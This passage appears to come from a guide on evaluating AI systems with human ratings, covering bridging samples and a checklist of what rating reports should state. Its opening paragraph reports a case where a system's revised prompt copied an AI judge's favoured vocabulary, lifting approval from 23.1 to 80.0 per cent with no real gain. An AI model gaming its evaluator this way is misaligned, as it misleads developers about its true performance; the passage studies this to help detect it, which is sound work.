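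The same thing can happen without any change to the model's weights. Wahi describes a system whose revised prompt copied an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of the system's explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

A developer therefore needs a new bridging sample from the trained system, rated by people in the target setting. Wahi suggests reporting the proxy and true performance scores, along with how much the gap between them has changed since before training. Taking small samples at several points during training would be better, because the developer could stop when the gap begins to grow.

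### What a report of ratings should state

Readers can't judge whether ratings apply to their own target setting unless the report describes the original one. It should state:

- the decision that the ratings were meant to inform, and the target setting;
- the place and equipment, including the share of raters who used phones, headphones or loudspeakers where this matters;
- the number, order and range of quality of the items in a session, the time allowed, and the exact instructions and scale;
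- how the researchers recruited and paid the raters, what the raters knew about the subject, and how many people took part as well as how many ratings they gave;
- whose requests the raters judged, and how much of the context they saw;
- whether people volunteered the ratings or answered a request, and what share of those asked responded;
- how many people each quality check removed, and whether the result changes when they are put back;
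- the version of each system and the dates of the ratings;
- the spread of single ratings and the uncertainty of each comparison, not just the averages;
- the shift, scale factor and reordering in any bridging sample, with their intervals, and whether the developer has trained the systems since.

Some of these facts cannot be recovered later, such as which raters used loudspeakers if nobody asked.
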